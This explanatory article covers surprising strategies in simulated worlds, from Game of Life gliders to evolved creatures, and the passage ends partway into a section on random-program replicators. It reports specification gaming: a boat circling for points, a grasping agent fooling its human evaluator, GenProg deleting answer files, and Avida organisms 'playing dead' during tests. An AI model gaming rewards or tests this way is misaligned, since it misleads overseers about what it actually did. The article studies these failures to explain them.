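# Unexpected high-level strategies from simple rules in simulated environments

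## What counts as an unexpected strategy arising from simple rules

Researchers build simulated worlds for purposes such as studying evolution, training robots cheaply and testing learning programs on games. Each world runs on low-level rules that determine, step by step, how objects move, what actions do and how programs execute. The builders then add a population that evolves or an agent that learns, and quite often it does things they had not planned. Some of these behaviours are clever and welcome, while others earn a top score by doing something useless or depend on a flaw in the simulated physics.

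For decades these stories travelled mostly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked people who evolve programs and simulated creatures for examples, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), added 26 from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Both papers set out to collect surprises, and researchers whose systems behaved as intended had no reason to contribute. The collections are therefore good evidence that surprises occur in many kinds of system, but poor evidence of how often.

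A high-level strategy here means a pattern of behaviour over many steps that is best described in terms the rules do not contain. For example, "build a shelter" is a high-level strategy if the rules cover only boxes, positions and forces. A world without learning is the easiest place to show how such a pattern can follow from simple rules, and why the person who wrote the rules might not foresee it.

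### A glider in the Game of Life

The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life, and the columnist Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made it famous. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time advances in ticks, and at each tick all the cells update at once:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
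- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies of overcrowding, and one with fewer than two dies of isolation.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

That is the entire physics. Nobody plays in the usual sense. Someone chooses a starting pattern and watches what becomes of it.

Take the five live cells shown at tick 0 below, where # marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one.

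```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first tick, the topmost cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cells just above the left end of the row and just below its middle each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The dead cell in the centre of the pattern has five, so it stays dead. Each later tick also brings two deaths and two births. By tick 2 the pattern is a mirror image of the original, flipped about a diagonal and slightly shifted. Geometers call this a glide reflection, hence the name "glider".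 By tick 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further right.

When a glider crosses the grid in Conway's Game of Life, the cells stay where they are and switch on and off. The rules cover only a cell, its eight neighbours and a few counts. They include nothing about gliders, diagonal movement or speed. Yet anyone who knows what a glider is can work out where one heading down and to the right will be after 400 ticks (100 cells in each direction, if nothing gets in the way) without counting neighbours. The glider description is much shorter than the cell-by-cell account and still predicts the pattern's position, which is a decent test of whether a high-level description is useful.

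Gliders also combine with other patterns. A "glider gun" emits new gliders at regular intervals, and an "eater" destroys gliders that hit it. The philosopher Mark Bedau describes in *Weak Emergence* (1997) how clusters of guns and eaters can work as AND, OR and NOT gates, and how Conway proved that such gates can form a computer that can run any algorithm. Rules are compositional when their effects chain and combine in this way, so that a few rules allow very many distinct situations.

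### Why the author of the rules can still be surprised

Conway knew his rules completely, having picked them after long experiment. Gardner reports that he wanted patterns that seem to grow forever but have no simple proof of endless growth, along with small patterns that change for a long time before they die out, freeze or fall into a cycle. He was aiming for unpredictability, and he got more of it than he expected. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 for settling the question before the end of 1970. In November of that year, a group at MIT won the prize with a gun, a pattern found by R. William Gosper that ejects a glider every 30 ticks. Each glider adds five live cells, so the population can grow without limit, which disproved the conjecture.

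The R pentomino, a smaller pattern of five cells joined edge to edge, is another example. When Gardner wrote his original column, Conway had followed it for 460 ticks and did not know how it would end. Others then ran it further and found that it settles down after 1,103 ticks, having thrown off six gliders and left still and blinking debris. When Bedau discussed the case, running the pattern was the only known way to learn this.

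Bedau calls this situation weak emergence. His definition requires a system made of small parts, a rule for how the parts change, which he calls the microdynamic, and a large-scale property that consists entirely of the arrangement and states of the parts. The property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". In a closed, deterministic world like Life, the external conditions are the starting pattern. Simulation means applying the rule to every part, one time step after another. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau 2002) contrasts this with a short-cut derivation, such as a formula that gives the state at any later time without working through the steps in between.

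By this standard, a lone glider crossing an empty board is a poor example, since four ticks are enough to work out everything it will do afterward. A random scatter of live cells is a better one. Bedau argues that, in general, the only way to find out whether it will produce a glider within a hundred ticks is to run the simulation.

Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, not about which ones people know. Even an ideal calculator would have to run the simulation, though it would do so faster than a person. The Game of Life offers a proof of something close to this. Because the game can contain a universal computer, a method for deciding whether any given pattern ever stabilises would also decide whether any given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. This proof concerns patterns in general. It does not show that the R pentomino in particular lacks a short cut,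 and nobody is likely to have such a proof for a walking robot or a game-playing agent. In those cases, the evidence usually supports only the weaker claim that no one had a short cut at the time. Bedau allows for stricter and looser versions of his notion, and other researchers have proposed tests and formulas for degrees of emergence.

Nothing here is mysterious, though the word "emergence" sometimes suggests it. Bedau distinguishes weak emergence from strong emergence, in which the whole would have causal powers that its parts and their interactions cannot account for. He finds no sign that strong emergence is useful in science. He also distinguishes weak emergence from trivial cases, such as a circle being round when none of its points is. Writers on language models use "emergent abilities" in a different sense, to mean skills that appear as models grow.

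Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that "significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations came from intuition, past experience or theory. They say explicitly that this makes surprise a matter of the experimenter's subjective experience. Bedau excludes accounts that base emergence on an observer's surprise, with good reason, since each can occur without the other. Someone who has watched thousands of random Life boards expects gliders and can estimate how often they appear, but still has to run each new board to see what it produces. An error in a scoring formula can surprise its author even though a colleague would have found it in a minute by checking the formula on paper.

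A claim that a strategy surprised its builders needs evidence of what they expected. The best evidence would be a prediction written down beforehand, but that is rare. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once someone has explained it, and ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. That seems fair up to a point, but experimenters also have a reason to remember being more surprised than they were, because surprise makes a better story.

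### How evolution and reinforcement learning search for behaviour

Conway's Game of Life has patterns but no strategies, because nothing in it favours one pattern over another. A strategy requires a process that tries many behaviours and keeps those that do well by some measure. This measure, which training or selection increases, is called the objective.

Digital evolution starts with a population of genomes, which are just data structures that encode a body, a controller or a program. The computer runs each one in the simulated world and gives it a number, its fitness. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, often mixing the genomes of two parents, drops the low scorers, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The formula for the number is the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls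 over. Nobody supplies a gait. Controllers that travel further leave more offspring, some of the offspring travel further still, and with luck a walk appears. (Some experiments have no fitness function at all. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever manages to copy itself persists.)

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, and most recent work represents this rule with a neural network. Training makes actions more likely when high reward tends to follow them. The goal is to maximize the long-run total, so a trained agent may give up reward now for more later. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, the designer of a household robot might give positive reward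 when a mug gets closer to the sink and negative reward when the mug breaks.

In both methods, the designer's goals guide the search almost entirely through the objective. If the fitness function measures distance, then elegance, safety and common sense influence the outcome only where they affect distance. Dharna and colleagues imagine rewarding the same household robot for reducing visible clutter; it might well learn to push things under the tables. Good and bad surprises both arise because a behaviour that no engineer would have thought of gets the same credit as the textbook one if it earns the same score.

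### Valid strategies, reward loopholes and simulator loopholes

Sometimes the search finds a strategy that does the intended task in the intended environment, but in a way the designers had not considered. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether they were on the trail and whether to turn, but not where the trail ended. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism got a perfect score by evolving a step counter that let it stop exactly at the end.

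A reward loophole is a less welcome kind of unexpected strategy, in which a flawed objective lets the agent earn reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough and included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent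 higher than human players.

A boat that races to the finish passes a limited number of targets, while a boat circling in the lagoon collects more reward on every lap, so given enough time circling earns more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as reward shaping, meaning small rewards on the way to a goal that would otherwise be hard to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In the simplest version of potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each situation a value Φ, such as progress along the course, and gives the difference Φ(after) − Φ(before) as reward at every step. Those differences add up to zero around a closed loop, so the boat would earn nothing from circling.

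OpenAI also suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations or from human feedback on their behaviour. Feedback helps because people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, but it also creates a new objective with its own loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues cite an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, where it looked to the human evaluator as if it was grasping the object.

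In a simulator loophole, the objective may be sensible, but the simulator's rules as coded permit something the designers thought impossible. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers fix this kind of loophole by changing the physics, whereas they fix a reward loophole by changing what they reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem is not limited to buggy simulators and could also occur in real deployment. The robot's designers had made a false assumption about their simulated world, probably without noticing it, and a system that manages real traffic could similarly depend on the assumption that the routing software has no security holes.

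Reward loopholes and simulator loopholes are both specification failures, in which behaviour scores well on the stated objective, or stays within the rules as coded, but is not what the designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues divide their anecdotes in nearly the same way, into misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs and legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, with a further group for results that resemble biology. Dharna and colleagues use comparable headings. The agreement counts for a little less because Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote the later collection with Dharna.

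Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable novelties on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. The judgement depends largely on what the designers wanted. The circling boat is a success if they only wanted to know whether a learning algorithm can raise a game score, and a failure if they wanted a boat race, though its behaviour is the same in both cases. Similarly, an organism that counts its steps and halts after a fixed number has solved the trail in front of it, but it would stop in the wrong place on a longer one. Whether that is a valid strategy or a loophole depends on whether the researchers wanted an organism that could follow that particular trail or trails in general.

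## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited their tests

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, described how he bred animated creatures instead of designing them. Each creature has a body of connected rectangular blocks and a controller that moves its joints. The same genome encodes both, so evolution can change a leg's shape and movement together. Sims wrote the physics and chose a measure of success, and left the creatures' shapes and movements to mutation and selection.

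The genome is a small network. Each node describes one block: its dimensions, the kind of joint that attaches it to its parent block, how far that joint bends, and some "neurons". A link can lead back to its own node, and several links can lead to the same node, so one description can produce a chain of body segments or a set of matching legs. The neurons take in joint angles, contact with surfaces and, in some experiments, the direction of a light, and apply functions such as sums, comparisons, memory and oscillating waves. The results become forces at the joints. Sims capped each force in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks at the joint, so thin limbs stay weak.

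A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, some as mutated copies of one parent and others as combinations of two. After 50 to 100 generations, Sims had swimmers that paddled, wagged a tail or wound through the water like snakes. On land he got inchworm-style crawlers, hoppers, walkers with a lizard-like gait, and some oddities that rocked along by wagging an appendage in the air. A population often converged on one design, so he ran many separate evolutions and inspected the best creatures from each. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how other groups later reproduced these results on standard PCs, whereas Sims had used a parallel supercomputer.

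### Creatures that travelled by falling over

Lehman and colleagues report that in his first attempts to evolve movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and simply fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

Rough arithmetic shows why falling scored so well. If an upright, uniform pole 10 metres tall topples while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves 5 metres to one side, which over ten seconds is an average speed of half a metre per second. The pole needs no muscles or coordination. A 20-metre pole averages one metre per second, so every mutation that makes the body taller raises the score at once. A walker needs suitable limbs, joints that bend the right way and a rhythm that pushes it forward more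 than back, and it may hardly move until it has most of these.

A tall body that starts upright has potential energy, which it converts into motion as it falls. Sims therefore added a settling phase before scoring, in which he ran each simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Frictionless ground can only push upward, so the centre of mass sinks straight down and the creature enters the scored period with no sideways speed from its fall.

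Sims took similar precautions when measuring swimming. He used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would earn little, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough.

### Free energy in simulated water

The swimmers also found a way to cheat that no change to the scoring would have removed. A physics simulator cannot follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces at one instant, works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator first did this by the Euler method, the simplest available. If Δt is the length of a time step, the Euler method computes:

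- new position = old position + old velocity × Δt
- new velocity = old velocity + old acceleration × Δt

The method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. They are nearly constant when things move slowly, but a part that twitches back and forth quickly can change direction within a few steps, so the method keeps applying outdated values.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the error can be. Its energy should stay constant, but the Euler method multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)² at each step, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. At a thousand steps per second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4 percent more energy every second, which drag from the water could easily hide. A weight that swings ten times per second multiplies its energy about fifty-fold every second. The swimmers were more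 complicated, but they exploited the same kind of error by quickly twitching small body parts, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The jumpers benefited from another bug, in the code that handles collisions. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air.

By the time Sims published, his simulator used a more accurate method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which calculates the forces several times per step, estimates the error and adjusts the step length accordingly. In his paper, Sims doesn't mention the twitching swimmers or the colliding corners, but he warns that any energy leaks, even from rounding, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He calls this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though probably not the most practical one. The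 project's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a blooper video showing some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

### How creatures defeated two measures of jumping

Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague built on this work with a different simulator. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presents an algorithm for evolving robot bodies and their neural controllers. In the experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, he bred creatures to jump as high above the ground as possible.

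Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. A tall body's centre of gravity is already high, and the score included that starting height as well as any height gained by jumping.

Krčah then changed the formula to ignore standing height. The new score was the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores zero, because its bottom block never leaves the floor. Some of the resulting creatures were extremely tall and had improved their scores nearly tenfold. When Krčah watched them move, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung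 up into the air as the head came down. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, the creature earned a high score for turning upside down.

The table compares Krčah's two formulas with Sims's formula for jumping, which tracks whichever part is lowest at each moment. The jumper has the dimensions that Lehman and colleagues report, and its centre of gravity is assumed to be halfway up. The sizes of the tower and the pole are invented for illustration. All scores are in centimetres.

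| Creature | Greatest height of the centre of gravity (Krčah, original) | Greatest height of the block that started lowest (Krčah, revised) | Greatest height of whichever part is lowest at the time (Sims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, rises 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 70 cm tall | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall, flips over | 60 | about 70 | close to 0 |

Krčah's centre-of-gravity formula ranks jumps correctly only if all the bodies have the same standing height, and the revised formula works only if the block that starts lowest stays lowest. People picture a jumping animal as meeting both conditions, which is probably why neither stood out as an assumption. The evolving bodies did not have to meet them. Once a formula rewards something easier than jumping, selection favours the bodies that do it, however strange they look, and a patch aimed at one strange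 body does not stop others that nobody has seen yet.

Sims's formula would not have rewarded the flipping pole, because the head comes down as the foot goes up. But it could have rewarded a creature that folded up long stilts faster than it fell, since every part of it would briefly have been well above the ground although it had never pushed off. Even a perfect formula would not have excluded creatures that exploited the bug with the colliding corners, because the bug really did throw them into the air.

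Patching can also take longer than people will tolerate. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and evolution soon produced a very low-energy structure with all the atoms at the same point in space. They patched the model to forbid this, but the next run violated another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

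### Large time steps and numeric overflow

Nick Cheney and colleagues extended Sims's approach to soft robots, whose bodies consist of many small cells, some of which act as muscles and others as stiff or soft support. Lehman and colleagues explain that, to save computing time, the simulator assumed creatures with more cells were less stable and simulated them in shorter time steps than creatures with few cells. Evolution could therefore change the accuracy of the physics by changing the number of cells, and the creatures shrank to a handful of cells.

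With long time steps, the bottom cells of such a creature could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. At a downward speed of 1 metre per second, a cell moves 1 mm in a step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 cm in a step of a hundredth. Once the simulator detected the overlap, it applied an upward force to push the cell out. The cell had met no resistance on the way in, so this push gave it extra energy, whereas real ground returns at most the energy it absorbs. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, a cell that sinks ten times as deep gains a hundred times the energy. The creatures used this extra energy to vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

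Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum creature size and adjusted the time step calculation.

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment had a less visible flaw. He wanted to evolve a program that stops an aircraft quickly but gently as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the braking pressure on the drums. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. They seemed able to stop even heavy bombers with hardly any strain. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

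The flaw was in how the simulation calculated the force on the aircraft. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a whole number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does when it passes 65,535. The evolved programs produced forces so large that the calculated value sometimes rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they get too large, so the original program may have converted its results to whole numbers at some stage.

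In *Generating Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved 80 of these controllers and ran them on 10,000 test cases to see whether independently evolved programs fail on different inputs. If they do, several versions running side by side can compensate for one another's mistakes. The programs did fail in different ways, although the best ones differed less. Lehman and colleagues add that the overflow led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, since it tries inputs and behaviour that a programmer would not think of.

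### Programs that passed their tests without working

The same problem turned up in software repair. GenProg fixes bugs in other programs by making random changes to the faulty code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. People write those tests, usually to catch the mistakes that human programmers make.

When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a small change that made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list passes because it has no numbers that could be out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. The people who wrote the tests had little reason to add that check, because hardly any human programmer would return an empty list as the sorted result.

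Lehman and colleagues describe two more cases. In one, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted all the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so the scores of all the other programs rose too. In the other case, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

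In the sorting case, the loophole was in the test's definition of success. In the case of the deleted files, the researchers made a further mistake by letting the programs alter the material used to grade them. In all these cases, the researchers eventually fixed the problem by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain kinds of behaviour.

The order of a test's questions can also give away the answers. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were edible. The experimenters changed which objects were edible every generation, so that no network could inherit the answers. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the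 objects in random order solved the problem.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Charles Ofria's experiment, which went through several rounds, is unusual because he was trying to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He used Avida, a system in which the "organisms" are short computer programs that copy themselves. An organism that performs certain computing tasks gets to run its code faster, and so replicates faster. Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. One way is to become robust, so that mutations do less harm. To study robustness on its own, he had to prevent organisms from gaining an advantage through speed alone.

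He therefore set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how quickly it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and returned the others to the population. Replication rates stopped rising for a while, as expected, but later began to climb again.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system therefore recorded no replication, and the mutants passed the test because they appeared no faster than their parents. They then replicated at full speed in the normal environment, where the inputs were different.

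The organisms could evolve to "play dead", as Lehman and colleagues put it, without knowing about the test. Mutations produce all sorts of changes, including code that happens to halt on certain inputs. The test eliminated fast mutants unless they had such code, and those that survived soon outbred their slower neighbours. Ofria had meant to remove faster replication, but his filter could detect it only during the test, so it selected for organisms that did not replicate faster there.

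Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer use their inputs to tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness in their inputs to perform the profitable tasks only some of the time. A mutant that always performed a task would always fail the test, but one that performed it half the time had a 50 percent chance of not performing it during the test and so appearing no faster than its parent. If it passed, it still benefited from the task half the time.

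Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the environment where the organisms lived, and removed in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could now avoid deletion only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, as Ofria had intended from the start. Both of the organisms' earlier tricks had worked because their behaviour in a brief, separate test could differ from their behaviour elsewhere.

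### The 2018 collection and its cases without loopholes

Most of these details survive because Lehman and colleagues made everyone behind a selected story a co-author, including Sims, Krčah, Cheney, Feldt and Ofria. The stories are thus first-hand, which is valuable for details missing from the original papers, but some depend on memories more than twenty years old. They also share the problems of selection and hindsight that affect any such collection.

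The organisers sorted their 32 anecdotes into four categories. Sims's falling creatures, Krčah's jumpers, GenProg's repairs and Ofria's organisms come under "misspecified fitness functions". The twitching swimmers, the vibrating soft robots and the aircraft brake come under "unintended debugging", because each revealed a fault in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they base this on experience, and nobody has counted. Most results in the other two categories, "exceeded experimenter expectations" and "convergence with biology", involve no cheating.

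Evolution sometimes solves the intended task despite a fault in the simulator. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air, and found that evolution suddenly took five times as long as before. A recent change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly toward distant targets. The evolved controller still reached them by slowly moving the elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until the arm reached the target.

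Antoine Cully and colleagues got a surprising result that did not come from a bug. They wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They planned to evolve a large repertoire of gaits in simulation beforehand, so that a damaged robot could quickly pick one that still worked. The team built the repertoire with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind, whereas ordinary evolutionary algorithms look for a single best solution. Gaits were sorted by the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of these fractions.

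In one combination, all six feet touched the ground 0 percent of the time. The team assumed that no gait could do this, but the algorithm found one. In the video, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Like the empty list, this gait meets the condition literally, but it also serves the team's purpose, which was to find as many different ways of walking as possible. A robot with damaged feet might well need a gait that does not use them.

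Some of Cheney's soft robots also evolved gaits like those of animals. One was an inchworm-like crawl driven by pairs of opposing muscles, comparable to the biceps and triceps. Another resembled a horse's gallop, with stiff, bone-like material supporting long thin limbs. Lehman and colleagues count these as convergence with biology. Some of Krčah's swimmers carried something like a vestigial organ, a tiny fin that appeared to do nothing. It had begun as a large block, added at random early in the creature's evolution, that later got in the way. Krčah's mutation rules could shrink or move a body part but never delete one, so evolution reduced the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

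Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, whose task was to drive toward a lamp. A well-known design by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg does this by letting each sensor drive the wheel on the opposite side, and the researchers wanted to know whether evolution would produce the same design. Often it did not. Some robots backed up to the lamp, and others spun in lopsided loops that gradually carried them to it. Watson and Ficici were able to explain why evolution had not produced Braitenberg's design.

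Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible controller settings produces this wasteful-looking spinning. Braitenberg's design works only within a small range of settings, because the robot has to balance slight turns to one side against slight turns to the other. The spinning robots also coped better with differences between individual machines, got stuck in corners less often and kept working at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's design could not correct its course quickly enough.

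## Self-replicating programs and ecosystems in worlds without a set goal

In most of the experiments described so far, a person chose a scoring rule and the computer kept whatever scored well. Other simulated worlds have no score, but selection still happens. Their inhabitants copy themselves with small variations, and the kinds that copy themselves most successfully become common.

Such worlds are almost as old as programmable computers. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, filled a row of 512 memory cells with numbers that copied themselves into other cells. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his rules and repeats some of his experiments. A number's value set how far and in which direction it copied itself, and two numbers that collided could produce a new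 one. Groups of numbers that reproduced only as a group soon appeared, along with parasites that needed a host. A world with the same rules everywhere did not keep producing new kinds, but change lasted longer when Barricelli used different rules in different patches.

### Tierra, where programs compete for memory and processor time

The ecologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware built a much richer world called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he wrote that he wanted digital organisms to evolve "structures or processes that were not designed-in or preconceived by the creator".

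Tierra's organisms are short computer programs in a shared block of memory, the "soup", which holds about 60,000 instructions. Memory serves as living space and processor time as energy. A scheduler lets each program execute a few instructions in turn. Once the soup is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It usually removes the oldest first, but a program that causes errors moves up the queue.

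The system mutates programs by flipping a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying errors are more frequent, with about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Mutations also arise because instructions occasionally misfire, for example by adding 2 or nothing instead of 1.

Ray ran the programs on a virtual computer, partly because self-copying code that evolved on real machines might turn into a virus that nobody could remove. He also needed a new programming language, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, often because a jump instruction gives the exact address of its target. In Tierra, a jump carries a short pattern of 0s and 1s. The system searches outward for the nearest pattern with the 0s and 1s swapped and continues from there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind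 by matching shapes rather than by address.

He then wrote a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which he first used to debug the simulator. It can only copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. One ancestor placed in an empty soup fills it with about 375 programs within about 400,000 executed instructions.

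### How a flipped bit produced parasites

The ancestor marks three important places in its code with these patterns:

```
1 1 1 1   beginning of the program
1 1 0 0   beginning of the copying procedure
1 1 1 0   end of the program
```

The second and third patterns differ by one bit. If a mutation changes the third symbol of the copying marker from 0 to 1, the program finds an "end" marker partway through its own code. It calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only the first 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying procedure.

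The offspring cannot reproduce alone in the soup, but its search for a copying procedure can extend into neighbouring programs. Ray's rules prevent programs from overwriting one another but allow them to read and execute one another's code. If a complete program lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the short program runs its neighbour's copying procedure and produces another short program. It uses its own processor time, so it harms the host only by competing with it. It competes well because its 45 instructions take less time to copy than the host's 80.

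Parasites of this kind typically appeared within the first few million instructions. They could not replace their hosts completely, because when hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying procedure in range. Their failed searches counted as errors, which brought them closer to deletion by the reaper. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles much like those of predators and prey.

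Some 79-instruction programs later evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that got around the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which exploited the parasites. A parasite that borrows a copying procedure normally regains control when the copying is done. If the procedure belongs to a hyper-parasite, control passes instead to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, which replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

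Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Shorter programs, 61 instructions long, then took over. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each one jumped to a pattern at the end of the program before it in memory, and execution continued from there into its own first instruction. Finally, 27-instruction cheats appeared between these neighbours and captured execution as it passed from one to the next.

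Parasites also changed which other programs survived. When Ray started a soup with twenty sizes of host and switched off mutation, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same hosts, sixteen sizes were left, including the parasite.

Some programs got better at copying themselves. The smallest independent replicator had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that a program at the end of a much longer run had "unrolled" its copying loop. The ancestor checked whether it had finished and jumped back to the start of the loop after copying each instruction, while the evolved program did so only after every three. Human programmers use the same technique, though Ray thought they would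 not have written it in such a muddled style.

The university magazine *Messenger* quoted Ray in 1992 as saying "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". This is better evidence of his surprise than a recollection decades later, but it still comes after the event. Ray notes in his paper that the operating system determines which relationships are possible between programs, such as parasite and host. Someone who read the rules carefully might have guessed that programs would run one another's code, since Ray had allowed it. The later sequence of defences and cheats would have been much harder to guess. Ray, an ecologist, also warns that biologists will tend to see what they already know in such a system. The mechanism is better evidence than a name like "social", which describes a few displaced jumps in 61 instructions.

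### Replicators from random programs

Ray started Tierra with a program that could already copy itself, and the builders of Avida, the system Ofria used, did the same. Tierra therefore shows what may happen once a program can copy itself, but not how copying begins. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes instead.

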